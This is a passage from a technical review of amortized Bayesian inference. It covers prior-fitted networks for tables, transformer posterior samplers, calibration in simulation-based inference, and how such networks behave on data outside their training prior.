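With ordinary averaging, the mean square of a feature typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The KL divergence grows with the square of this error, so the gap shrinks as 1/n. Second-order pooling removes this term, and Young puts the remaining gap at order 1/n². In a numerical test with three features, the fitted rates were $n^{-0.81}$ and $n^{-1.75}$:

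| Observations | Gap, averaging | Gap, second-order pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0082 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.00053 |
| 500 | 0.0014 | 0.000028 |

The test used ideal features derived from the kernel, not features learned by a trained network. With eight features and 50 observations, the two methods had the same gap, so the benefit of pooling depends on the setting. Young leaves open whether attention can recover the second-order information. Kang and colleagues' hand-built transformer suggests that it can with several layers, which compute the variance by repeated correction rather than from a single average.

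Label contamination is the source of error that more observations cannot remove. Young calls it irreducible in networks that compute uncertainty from a summary containing the outcomes, and recommends computing the variance from the locations alone. The theorem does not show that it is irreducible, because it gives only an upper bound, and such a network could in principle learn to ignore the outcomes when it computes the variance. The recommendation also assumes a known kernel. If the function's smoothness is unknown, erratic outcomes are evidence for wider uncertainty, which a variance based only on locations would not reflect.

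### Whole posteriors from a transformer

In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to draw samples from the posteriors of standard statistical models. An encoder like that of a prior-fitted network reads the dataset, and a decoder then turns random noise into parameter values by flow matching. In training, a program draws parameters, generates a dataset from them, draws a noise vector, and picks a random point on the line between the noise and the parameters. The network learns to predict the direction from noise to parameters at that point. To generate a sample, the network starts from new noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps.

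The study covered 17 variants of regression, factor analysis (which explains many measured variables by a few hidden factors) and Gaussian mixtures (which divide data into clusters). Each variant had its own network, and each dataset had only 25 or 50 observations. The reference was an exact formula where one existed and otherwise Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC. The study compared the networks with variational methods, which have no amortization gap because they optimize an approximation separately for each dataset. Their accuracy is still limited by the family of distributions chosen for the approximation.

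The main metric is the accuracy of a random forest trained to distinguish a method's samples from the reference samples. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far one set of samples has to move to match the other. The researchers also used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares averages of many functions of the samples. For each metric, the table gives the transformer's score first, then the score of the variational method that did best on that metric.

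| Models and data | Classifier score | Wasserstein-2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, synthetic | 0.657 / 0.711 | 0.556 / 1.580 |
| Regression, real | 0.648 / 0.664 | 0.387 / 0.370 |
| Factor analysis, synthetic | 0.568 / 0.987 | 0.409 / 1.955 |
| Factor analysis, real | 0.751 / 0.902 | 0.583 / 0.251 |
| Mixtures, synthetic | 0.825 / 0.985 | 4.348 / 7.489 |
| Mixtures, real | 0.881 / 0.957 | 10.691 / 11.521 |

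On synthetic data, the transformer's amortization error was smaller than the variational methods' error. In the classifier test, its lead was largest in factor analysis. Among the regression variants, its lead was largest where a gamma prior skewed the posterior. Its results on real data were less consistent. In factor analysis with 15 variables and five hidden factors, its classifier score worsened from 0.684 on synthetic data to 0.988 on real data, and its Wasserstein distance was about 14 times that of the best variational method. Reuter and colleagues suspect numerical problems in the distance calculation, but a poor match between the real data and the training data seems more likely, because the variational method did better on all three metrics in this case.

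The transformer also did slightly worse than the best variational methods on real data in logistic regression, and clearly worse in regression with gamma-distributed outcomes. In two of the four mixture variants, the classifier could always separate the transformer's samples from the reference, even on synthetic data, although the transformer still did better on the other two metrics.

Similar samples did not guarantee good predictions. In regression with a gamma prior on the coefficients, the transformer had the best classifier score on synthetic data, 0.621, where a good sampler should score close to 0.5. Yet its typical error when predicting outcomes from the posterior mean was 0.70, compared with 0.49 for HMC. The HMC reference is also open to doubt. In the one variant with an exact formula, HMC scored 0.745 against the exact samples on synthetic data, and the transformer scored 0.765.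 HMC involves no amortization, so most of the transformer's excess over 0.5 there probably has another cause.

Another comparison nearly isolates the amortization gap. In logistic regression on synthetic data, a correlated normal distribution optimized separately for each dataset scored 0.534, so the normal family was adequate. A transformer that output a normal distribution scored 0.909, while the flow-matching version scored 0.532. As in the autoencoder experiments, the flexible output helped even when the posterior had a simple shape. The comparison is not exact, because the two normal approximations minimized the KL divergence in opposite directions.

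Whether the transformer saves time over HMC depends on how many datasets it is used on. For factor analysis, training took about four hours, and the transformer then needed 31 seconds per dataset while HMC needed 248, so it saved time overall after about 66 datasets. For regression, training took 15 hours, and the transformer then needed 108 seconds per dataset while HMC needed 120, so it would break even only after about 4,300 datasets. The variational methods took 12 to 20 seconds on regression and needed no prior training.

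### Overconfidence and lost information in simulation-based inference

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters into data but no formula for the likelihood. In simulation-based inference, they can train a network on simulated pairs to predict a distribution over parameters from data, using log loss. The exact posterior is again the unique optimum. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, note that fields such as astrophysics and genomics can require thousands or millions of such inferences, too many to run MCMC separately for each.

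Hermans and colleagues warned in *A Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2022) that the resulting posteriors can be overconfident. An overconfident posterior is too narrow, so its 90% regions contain the true parameters less than 90% of the time. A scientist who relies on these regions may rule out the true parameters.

Later researchers added penalties to the training loss. In *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) describe balancing losses, which favour more cautious posteriors, and a loss that penalizes incorrect coverage. They object that a network can satisfy both by ignoring the data and returning the prior. For example, if a coin's bias is drawn from a uniform prior, a network that ignores the flips can always return the interval from 0.05 to 0.95, which will contain the true bias 90%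 of the time.

Their own work concerns networks with two parts. A summary network compresses the data x into a short list of numbers s, and an inference network turns s into a posterior q over the parameters θ. Under log loss, the error splits accordingly:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid s)\big) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid s)\big)}_{\text{lost in the summary}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid s)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid s)\big)}_{\text{failure of inference}}$$

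Training can get stuck with a large summary term. If part of the summary carries no information about a parameter, the inference network learns to ignore that part. This almost eliminates the training signal that could make that part informative, so the posterior for the parameter stays close to the prior. Such a network can be well calibrated and still have a large gap.

To locate the failure, Olischläger and colleagues compute correlations between linear combinations of the summary numbers and linear combinations of the posterior means from a reference method such as MCMC. The smallest of these canonical correlations indicates how well the summary preserves the worst-represented direction in parameter space. A low value suggests that the summary network is at fault. If the value is near 1 but the posterior is poor, the inference network is the likelier cause.

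In a test on simulated gravitational lensing images with 17 parameters, the smallest correlation was 0.61 or 0.73, depending on the type of inference network. Adding a loss that trains the summary to predict the posterior means raised the smallest correlation to at least 0.87 and improved the estimates without worsening calibration. In a study of social contacts among mice, three of the four summary networks already had high correlations, and the extra loss did not improve them.

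The diagnostic checks only whether the posterior means are linearly recoverable, so it can miss other losses of information. Young's two pairs of locations differ in their posterior variance, so a summary could preserve every mean, score close to 1 and still lose the information needed for the network's uncertainty estimates. Olischläger and colleagues suggest that variances or tail quantiles may be better training targets when calibration is the problem, but they have not tested this.

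### Correcting the answer for one dataset

Users can also repair a network's posterior after training, at the price of extra computation for each dataset. Importance weighting draws parameter values from the network's posterior and gives each draw the weight

$$w = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{q(\theta \mid x)}$$

Importance weights are larger for draws that the network produces too rarely. As the number of draws grows, the weighted sample converges to the exact posterior, provided that the network's distribution q covers every region where the posterior has nonzero probability.

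The number of draws needed depends on how q is wrong. If the posterior is normal with one parameter and the network doubles its standard deviation, 100 weighted draws are about as useful as 66 exact ones. With the same error on 17 independent parameters, 10,000 weighted draws are about as useful as nine exact ones. Overconfidence is worse because once the network's standard deviation falls below 71% of the true one, the weights have infinite variance and a few draws can dominate the result.

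Uneven weights are a useful warning that q may be a poor approximation, but Cremer and colleagues point out that the variance of the weights is unreliable when q misses an important peak. If a posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and the network finds only one, the weights can be almost identical even though q misses half of the probability.

Refinement instead adjusts the approximation by optimizing the ELBO for the dataset at hand. Cremer and colleagues used 100 random draws per step and stopped only after about 1,000 steps without improvement, so each image required at least 100,000 evaluations. Because this took so much computation, they measured the gaps on only 1,000 images each of digits and clothing, and on 100 colour photos. They started from the prior, but *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes starting from the network's output,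 which can save many steps. Refinement closes the amortization gap but leaves the approximation gap. An MCMC run that starts from the network's output can close both if it runs long enough, but it loses much of the speed that was the reason for training the network.

All of these corrections need the likelihood p(x | θ), which many scientific simulators do not provide. Users of such simulators can train a second network to approximate the likelihood, but its errors carry over into the corrected posterior.

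## How well prior-fitted networks reproduce their target

Developers of prior-fitted networks (PFNs) define the training prior and can generate as much data from it as they want. A shortage of data therefore shouldn't keep a PFN from matching the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) under that prior, and any remaining gap should come mostly from the network or its training. People also use PFNs on real tables, for example to predict which customers will leave or which borrowers will default.

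### Training and using a PFN

Suppose the prior covers small neural networks that turn four numeric columns into a yes-or-no label. In the procedure of Müller and colleagues, each training step has four parts:

1. A program draws random weights for a small network. These weights fix the rule that links columns to labels, which is the task.
2. The program fills in random rows and uses the rule to label them.
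3. The PFN receives some rows with their labels (the context) and other rows without labels (the queries).
4. The PFN outputs a probability for each hidden label, and the program adjusts the PFN's weights to reduce the log loss.

Each training step uses a new rule, so memorizing old rules doesn't help. After training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies the labelled rows of a real table as context and the unlabelled rows as queries, and one forward pass returns a prediction for every query.

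Because the transformer has no positional information, the order of the context rows cannot affect the forecast. Queries can attend to the context but not to one another. For numeric outcomes, the output bins are sized to be equally likely under the prior. During training, the program varies the context size, drawing each size with probability inversely proportional to the number of queries it leaves. With 100 rows per dataset, it draws a 99-row context, which leaves one query, 50 times as often as a 50-row context, which leaves 50. Müller and colleagues note that because every dataset is new, a lower training loss always means a closer match to the posterior predictive distribution.

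### The first tests and their weak reference

A Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters has a posterior predictive distribution that can be computed exactly. On problems with five inputs and up to 2,000 examples, Müller and colleagues' prior-fitted network had a log loss very close to that of the exact distribution, and training on more datasets narrowed the gap.

In the next experiment, the process's smoothness, scale and noise were drawn at random, so the PPD had no formula. The PFN had a lower log loss than both standard approximations, one using only the most probable settings and the other averaging over many settings with MCMC. It was also more than 200 times faster than the first and at least 1,000 times faster than MCMC.

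The last test used Bayesian neural networks, which have a prior over their weights. The tasks had three or eight columns and 100 context rows. The PFN matched the log loss of MCMC about 10,000 times faster, and when fully trained, it did better.

These results show that a PFN can beat a short MCMC run, but not how close it comes to the exact PPD. The exact PPD has the lowest possible expected loss, so a reference that loses to the PFN must be inexact. For the Bayesian neural networks, the reference was a single MCMC chain. The posterior over a network's weights has many separate peaks, and one chain may visit only a few of them. Hülskamp and colleagues add that the published code covers only part of the experiments and contains inconsistencies that limit what some of the experiments show.

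### A stronger reference on realistic tables

The priors behind current PFNs for tables are more complicated. Most use structural causal models, in which a random graph determines how each variable depends on others and on noise. Some variables become columns of the table, one becomes the label, and the rest stay hidden. MCMC requires the probability of a dataset under each possible model, which is infeasible to compute for these priors. Computing it would involve averaging over the hidden variables, handling the jumps where numbers become categories, and searching over graphs of different sizes. TabICLv2, an openly available PFN for tables, also discards training datasets whose labels are too hard to predict, which the calculation would have to account for.

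Hülskamp and colleagues took the columns from the structural causal models used to train TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, but generated the labels with a Bayesian neural network. The columns are therefore correlated and of mixed types, as in real tables, yet MCMC can still estimate the PPD. The labelling network has four input columns and two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units. They trained TabICLv2 networks from scratch on this prior, and on a simpler one with normally distributed columns, using 3.2 million tables per network.

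The reference forecast for each test task averages 24,000 labelling networks, with 1,000 draws kept from each of 24 MCMC chains. Its log loss stopped improving after about 12 chains. The test uses 512 tasks per labelling-network size and contexts from 4 to 4,096 rows, which makes it much harder than the 2021 test.

This time MCMC had the lower loss, but only slightly. The size of the gap depended on which table sizes were common in training. When the number of rows was uniform between 16 and 4,608, only about 2% of training tables had fewer than 100 rows, and the PFN was weakest on small contexts. When the logarithm of the number of rows was uniform instead, about a third of tables were that small and only 12% were in the upper half of the range, and the PFN was weakest on large contexts.

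The PFN's error was concentrated more in particular inputs than in particular tasks. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total KL divergence with 64 context rows, and over 80% with 1,024 or more. The worst 10% of tasks never accounted for more than a third. The inputs with the largest errors were mostly near the decision boundary, where both labels are about equally likely.

Hülskamp and colleagues conclude that the error is confined to inputs that are rare under the prior. The effect of table size supports this, and so does a test in which they multiplied normally distributed columns by factors of up to three. At a factor of three, a typical row is so far from the centre that the prior produces one like it only about once in 3.5 million rows. With 64 or more context rows, the gap grew steadily with the factor.

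The concentration near the decision boundary is weaker evidence for rarity, because it would appear even if the network made the same error in log odds everywhere. For a small error δ in the log odds of a forecast p, the KL divergence is about p(1 − p)δ²/2, so the same δ produces about 25 times as much divergence at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01.

The PFN's forecasts differ from the reference by a small but real amount. With 4,096 context rows, the PFN's KL divergence from the pooled reference was 5.5 times that of a single chain, or 11 times for the network trained with log-uniform table sizes. If the PFN were equivalent to one more chain, its forecast would fall outside the range of the other 24 chains' forecasts about 8% of the time. It fell outside that range for over a third of inputs, and the log-uniform network's did for over two thirds. On large contexts, the PFN was also less confident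 than the reference where it should have been most confident.

In a similar test with numeric outcomes, the PFN again came very close to MCMC. Most of the gap at medium context sizes came from tasks with little noise, where the posterior narrows quickly and the PFN's forecast stayed too wide. At the largest contexts, the PFN did better than MCMC on these tasks because the pooled chains were too spread out. Part of the PFN's apparent improvement at large contexts therefore comes from the reference getting worse, even with 24 chains.

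### Checks against exact sums and long MCMC runs

For some priors, a computer can calculate the exact posterior by listing every possibility. In *LinearPFN*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) trained a PFN on linear models in which each predictor, and each interaction between two predictors, has either no effect or a normally distributed one. The network outputs a forecast and, for each effect, the probability that it is present and its average size. With five predictors or fewer, there are at most 1,450 combinations of effects, so the researchers could sum over all of them.

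On new datasets drawn from the prior, the network's estimates of effect size correlated at 0.993 with the exact ones. It ranked real effects above absent ones almost as reliably as the exact posterior, with a difference of 0.0026 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The gap was larger on a harder benchmark that took its predictor columns from real social-science tables. The benchmark also gave equal weight to sparse and dense sets of effects and to weak and strong signals, although dense sets and strong signals are rare under the prior. On the 2,299 datasets small enough for an exact answer, the network's typical error in effect size was 0.065, 30% higher than the exact posterior's 0.050. This is consistent with errors being concentrated in rare cases, but the benchmark changed both the columns and the mix of cases, so either could be responsible.

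Ecologists estimate an animal's diet from the chemical isotopes in its tissue, usually with MCMC runs that take minutes to hours. Parnell, Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, instead trained three networks to output the posteriors, one for each way the standard model treats variation among animals. They scored each posterior against the true diet with the continuous ranked probability score, which penalizes distributions that are off-centre or too wide. For the two usual versions of the model, the networks scored 3–4% worse than MCMC on new data drawn from the prior. The networks' 95% intervals were 4–9% wider than MCMC's and contained the true diet 96–97% of the time.

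The third version shows how misleading a weak reference can be. On the datasets where MCMC converged, the network scored 8–12% worse than MCMC. But MCMC failed to converge on 37 of the 100 test datasets, and over all 100, the network's average score was 3.6% better than MCMC's. An approximation could outscore exact posteriors only by luck.

### Three sources of error in training

No one can compute the PPD for the full prior of TabICLv2, so the error there has to be studied indirectly. Hülskamp and colleagues divide the amortization error into three parts. Write R for expected log loss under the prior, $\hat q$ for the trained network, $q_M$ for the network with the lowest possible loss on the M training datasets, and q* for the best network that the architecture allows:

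$$R(\hat q) - R(\text{PPD}) = \underbrace{R(\hat q) - R(q_M)}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{R(q_M) - R(q^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(q^*) - R(\text{PPD})}_{\text{approximation}}$$

Estimation error comes from having a finite number of training datasets, and more of them should reduce it. Approximation error comes from the limits of the architecture, and a larger network should reduce it. Optimization error arises because training stops short of the best weights for its data, and it can remain even with more datasets and a larger network.

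To measure estimation error, the researchers trained groups of four small networks on different numbers of datasets, M, and compared their average loss with that of a network trained on a million or more. They used TabICLv2 networks and nanoTabPFN, a simplified version of TabPFN, another PFN. The number of training steps stayed the same, so networks with fewer datasets trained on each one more often. The excess loss fell as $M^{-\alpha}$, with α between 0.86 and 1.14 depending on the network. Statistical theory predicts 1/M, so that ten times as many datasets leave a tenth of the error. At this rate, estimation error becomes negligible for a PFN trained on millions of generated datasets.

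### Error that averaging removes

The other two parts have no direct measure, but separately trained networks give a clue. If several networks with the same design and the same prior give different forecasts for the same input, at most one of them can be exactly right. Let $q_1, \dots, q_K$ be K such networks, $\bar q$ the average of their forecasts, A(q) the amortization error of q, and R(q) its expected log loss, as before. Hülskamp and colleagues show that

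$$\frac{A(q_1)+\dots+A(q_K)}{K} = \underbrace{A(\bar q)}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\frac{R(q_1)+\dots+R(q_K)}{K} - R(\bar q)}_{\text{removable}}$$

The removable part is never negative, and it is zero only when all the networks agree. For example, suppose the PPD gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and two networks give it 0.5 and 0.8:

| Forecast | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence from the PPD (bits) |
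|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.50 | 0.029 |
| Network 2 | 0.80 | 0.151 |
| Mean of the two divergences | – | 0.090 |
| Averaged forecast | 0.65 | 0.008 |

The networks have an average error of 0.090 bits. Averaging their forecasts removes 0.082 bits, leaving a shared error of 0.008 bits. If both networks had forecast 0.8, averaging would have removed nothing and the shared error would have been 0.151 bits, so agreement between networks doesn't prove that their forecasts are correct.

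Averaging the networks' forecasts always does at least as well as the networks do on average, but it can do worse than the best one. If network 1 had forecast exactly 0.6, averaging that with 0.8 would have made the forecast worse.

Averaging the networks' forecasts removes part of their average amortization error. This part equals the networks' average log loss minus the log loss of the averaged forecast. Both losses can be estimated on new data from the prior, without knowing the posterior predictive distribution. This method can't measure the error that remains in the averaged forecast, so it gives only a lower bound on the networks' average amortization error.

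### More data and larger networks barely reduce disagreement

A simple measure of disagreement is the share of test rows for which two networks pick different labels as the most likely. Hülskamp and colleagues measured it as they increased the training data and the size of the network:

| Change | Test data | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training datasets, small TabICLv2 | Real tables | 9.1% | 7.6% |
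| More training datasets, small nanoTabPFN | Real tables | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 1.5 to 9 million weights, TabICLv2 | Real tables | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| 1.5 to 9 million weights, TabICLv2 | Synthetic tables | 9.4% | 8.2% |

The first two rows cover the range above about 10,000 training datasets, where disagreement levels off after a fast initial fall. Over the full range of M, estimation error fell 30- to 50-fold. More data therefore made the networks more accurate but did not eliminate their disagreement. Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the lasting disagreement mainly to optimization error (training runs that differ only in their random draws end at different solutions), possibly with some approximation error.

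Most of these figures come from real tables, which may differ from the prior. But disagreement also levels off on synthetic tables, and the larger networks helped even less there. The forecasts of four 9-million-weight networks diverged from their average by 0.020 bits on synthetic data. When forecasts differ only a little, this divergence is about equal to the removable error, so the average network's amortization error under TabICLv2's own prior is probably at least 0.02 bits. How much additional error the networks share is unknown.

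Averaging the forecasts of separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) removes part of this error in practice. On 30 real classification datasets with 1,000 context rows, within the trained range, ensembles improved the log predictive density (the negative of the log loss) by 1.7–3.1% over their average member. An ensemble did about as well as a single network of the next larger size. Most ensembles had eight members, but those of the largest network had four, which explains part of their smaller gain.

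The researchers also tried methods that vary the weights around a single trained solution. Variational learning gained 0.2–2.5% within the trained range and nothing beyond it. Running MCMC chains from the ensemble's members added at most 0.42% to the ensemble's gain. The useful differences are mostly between separate training runs, which fits the explanation that separate runs end at different solutions.

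The pattern holds for full-size TabICLv2 networks with 27.5 million weights. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight of them in three stages, using larger tables each time. On tables with more than 10,240 rows of context, the average network improved by 6.0% from the first stage to the third. Yet the ensemble's advantage over its average member stayed between 0.7% and 0.9% at every stage and for every range of table sizes.

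Averaging four networks gave about 85% of the gain from averaging eight. If the networks' errors were small and independent, the expected figure would be 86% (0.75/0.875), because averaging K networks would remove a fraction 1 − 1/K of the error that differs between them. By the same calculation, even an unlimited number of networks would add only about a seventh to the gain from eight. Averaging more networks does not remove the error they share.

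### What a fixed network can learn from a longer table

TabPFN was trained with at most 1,023 context rows, yet its forecasts kept improving on larger tables. The training objective can't explain this because it covers only table sizes within the trained range. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, explains it by treating the trained PFN as an ordinary statistical method with fixed settings. The forecast error then consists of variance, which is how much the forecast depends on which rows happened to be in the table, and bias, which is the difference between the average forecast and the true probability.

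The forecast's variance shrinks as the table grows if no single row has much influence. Nagler proves that if replacing one of n rows changes the forecast by at most a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$, the forecast stays within about $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ of its average. This distance shrinks to zero if α is above one half. Attention meets the condition with α = 1 because its weights sum to one and its scores are bounded, so each row's weight is of order 1/n. This holds for any setting of the network's parameters, trained or not.

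Bias is harder to remove. For example, a simpler method might forecast the label at x by averaging the labels of all rows within 0.3 of x. If the true probability of a 1 is x² and the inputs are spread evenly, the average at x = 0.5 approaches 0.28 as the table grows, although the true value is 0.25. Adding rows reduces the variation around 0.28, but the average would approach 0.25 only if the window also narrowed as rows were added.

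Nagler proves a similar result for any predictor that meets the condition on single rows. If the predictor's bias vanishes for a rich enough set of tasks, then in the limit its forecast must depend only on rows very close to the query. Attention with fixed weights doesn't have this property. It gives more weight to rows similar to the query, but the numbers of similar and dissimilar rows grow in proportion as the table grows, so the dissimilar rows keep their share of the total weight.

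Nagler measured TabPFN's bias and variance on 500 simulated datasets of five columns. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of rows. The bias fell until about 1,000 rows, roughly the largest dataset size used in TabPFN's training, and then levelled off above zero. When Nagler gave TabPFN only the rows nearest to each query, for example about 60 out of 10,000, the bias kept falling, but the variance was slightly higher.

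A PFN can therefore become more accurate on larger tables while falling further behind the exact PPD, which under suitable conditions converges to the truth or to the closest distribution that the prior allows. Parnell and colleagues saw a related effect when they gave one of their diet networks up to 5,000 animals, five times the training maximum. Its intervals were still calibrated, but they were up to 30% wider than those of MCMC and narrowed little as animals were added. *SelectPFN* (2026) cites a proof by Melnychuk and colleagues that a PFN's posterior for a treatment effect can also fail to converge to the true effect.

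Nagler's proof for transformers covers a single layer, and the simulation used the first version of TabPFN. Newer designs may avoid part of the problem. TabICLv2, for example, multiplies its attention scores by a factor that depends on the number of rows. If that factor grows with the number of rows, the weight on dissimilar rows can shrink towards zero. The proof does not address whether training makes the factor grow at the right rate.

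## Behaviour on data the training prior does not cover

Bayes' rule can only reweight possibilities that the prior contains. Suppose the prior on a coin's probability of heads is uniform from 0 to 0.5, and the coin then comes up heads in 8 of 10 flips. The exact posterior predictive distribution (PPD) gives the next head a probability of 0.44, compared with 0.75 under a uniform prior from 0 to 1. After 80 heads in 100 flips, the restricted prior gives 0.49, and more data cannot raise the forecast above 0.5. If the true probability is 0.8, the expected log loss stays about 0.28 bits per flip above the minimum.

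The posterior narrows around 0.5, the closest bias the prior allows, much as it would narrow around the true bias if the prior included it, so its shape does not show that the prior excludes the truth. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter point out that the likelihood is a product over observations, so confidence in the closest wrong answer grows exponentially with the data. In one of their examples, a Gaussian process becomes steadily worse at modelling a sudden step as it receives more data.

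### Why training leaves these forecasts open

For a network trained on coins from the restricted prior, matching the forecast of 0.44 lowers the training loss somewhat, because 8 heads in 10 flips occur about once in 170 training sequences. But 80 heads in 100 flips occur about once in 150 billion sequences, so a network that predicts 0.49 there has practically the same training loss as one that predicts 0.8. The prior gives every finite sequence of flips some probability, but a training run of realistic length is unlikely to include the extremely rare ones, so in practice training does not cover them.

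Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained 100 small networks, differing only in their random seed, to classify the inputs 0 and 1. All of them classified those two inputs correctly, but their predictions for inputs in between varied widely. Adding a little noise to the training inputs covered the values in between and made the predictions much more consistent. In another experiment, they gave a prior-fitted network datasets that were less and less likely under its prior. Its predictions matched the posterior predictive distribution at first, but the network then began copying the labels of the nearest points, even though the datasets still had nonzero probability under the prior.

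### Five terms in the error on real tasks

Hülskamp and colleagues work out how such cases enter a PFN's error in use. They compare the PFN's expected log loss with that of a forecaster who knows each task. A case here is a task together with a context size, and λ is the share of real cases that the training prior can generate. The excess loss is then

$$\text{coverage} + \lambda\,\big(\text{amortization} + \text{context} + \text{transport}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}$$

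| Term | Meaning | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | KL divergence from the real task to the closest task in the prior | No |
| Amortization | The network's error relative to the exact PPD, under the training prior | No |
| Context | The exact PPD's loss from not knowing the task, under the training prior | No |
| Transport | Adjustment for real cases that are easier or harder than the prior's average | Yes |
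| Off-support | The network's loss minus that of the closest task, on cases the prior cannot generate | Yes |

The coverage, transport and off-support terms make up the prior error from the first section. Transport can be negative when real tasks are easy. Suppose a network's excess loss is 0.01 bits on half of the prior's tasks and 0.03 bits on the other half, for an average of 0.02. If users only bring tasks from the easier half, transport is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 bits. Transport is usually nonzero even for the exact PPD, because some tasks are harder to identify from the data than others.

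If a network is trained on the restricted coin prior but every real coin has a bias of 0.8, λ is zero and only the coverage and off-support errors remain. The coverage error is 0.28 bits, the divergence from a bias of 0.8 to the closest permitted bias, 0.5. A network that predicts 0.5 has no off-support error, so its excess loss is 0.28 bits. One that predicts 0.8 has an off-support error of −0.28 bits, which cancels the coverage error. One that predicts 0.3 has an off-support error of 0.49 bits and an excess loss of 0.77 bits.

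A context longer than any in training also counts as off-support, even if the task is familiar. The off-support term cannot be negative for a familiar task, because the closest task in the prior is the true one and no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. A network can therefore gain from leaving its prior only when the task is new. Hülskamp and colleagues say measuring coverage, transport and off-support error for real PFNs remains an open problem.

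### When the task is new

The exact PPD averages over many functions in the prior, so it can produce a function that the prior does not contain. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained a PFN only on noisy step functions, each with a single jump. Given points along a smooth curve, it predicted a smooth curve, because many steps with different positions were still plausible and their average is smooth. Another PFN, trained on sine curves and straight lines, could fit a slightly sloping sine, which earlier researchers had thought impossible. The exact PPD does this too.

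The averages may not be useful. A PFN trained on sine curves of one frequency predicted a nearly flat line when the data came from a sine curve of another frequency. No horizontal shift of the training-frequency curve fitted the data well, so the PPD averaged over many shifts, and the peaks and troughs cancelled.

Recombining functions from the prior also fails when each function fits the data badly on its own. For example, a bump that is 1 in the middle third of the range and 0 elsewhere is exactly the average of two single-step functions, one that rises from −1 to 1 at the start of the bump and one that falls from 1 to −1 at the end. But each of these is wrong by 1 on two thirds of the points. A step from 0 to 0.5 at the start of the bump and its mirror image are each wrong by only 0.5 on two thirds of the points. They therefore have far more posterior weight, but their average rises by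 just 0.25 at the bump. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter found this kind of flattened prediction in both the exact PPD and the network, and more data did not help.

With enough examples, one family of functions usually fits better than the rest, and averaging over families becomes selecting one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each on all three. On an unfamiliar family, a transformer's error approached that of a model from its training family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions predicted quadratic data as if it were linear. Its error peaked at 20 examples, equal to the number of input dimensions, as is known to happen in linear regression.

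A transformer trained on all three families did about as well as the best single-family transformer on four new families, including cubic functions. Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the ideal predictor on a mixture of linear tasks. The predictor gives a training task more weight if its function fits the examples well, and more weight if its inputs resemble the current ones. These two effects can conflict, so familiar-looking inputs can shift weight towards a function that fits the examples less well. This weighting follows from Bayes' rule, so a good approximation to the posterior predictive distribution should select the closest known family.

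Wang and colleagues also tested the language model Llama-3-8B on sorting word vectors into ten classes by a random linear rule, a task unlikely to have appeared in its training data. Accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, even with about 1,000 examples. It was much higher when the sequence repeated the same ten examples, which let the model look up the answer. A small transformer trained on the classification task learned it well, so the task is not too hard for the architecture.

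*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that some networks generalize beyond their training prior. The tasks were linear functions of ten inputs, with weight vectors on the unit sphere. Each network trained only on vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction, a region called a cap. With caps below about 120°, networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well over the whole sphere. Noise with a variance of 0.25 raised the transition to about 135°.

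The exact posterior predictive distribution for a cap cannot predict accurately on tasks far outside the cap. For a task in the direction opposite the centre of a 120° cap, predicting with the closest task in the cap gives an expected squared error of 1, the same as always predicting zero. Goddard and colleagues use the closest task as their Bayesian baseline, which is somewhat too pessimistic because the posterior mean can lie inside the sphere. But no average of tasks in the cap has an error below 0.25, and the networks' errors were close to zero.

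In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. A network that used the whole sphere as its prior would therefore do only slightly worse on its training tasks. For the 120° cap, its excess log loss over an entire sequence would be at most $\log_2(1/0.94)$, or 0.09 bits. The limit is 1 bit for a 90° cap and about 20 bits for a 15° cap. Goddard and colleagues trained with squared error, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that generalization appeared at wide angles because using the whole sphere as the prior barely increased the training loss there. The task-diversity threshold may have a similar explanation.

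Generalization also depended on the number of tasks. In 480 further networks trained on 4 to 2,048 tasks, those trained on few tasks memorized them. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalized only within that cap, and generalizing everywhere required both many tasks and a wide cap. When given few examples, networks trained on caps of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares because they could use information from training about the likely direction. Networks trained on wider caps did only about as well as least squares.

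### When the inputs are unlike any simulation

Scientists who infer parameters with a network trained on simulations face a related problem when their simulator cannot produce data like the real data for any parameter values. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) calls this mismatch the simulation gap, which is its established name.

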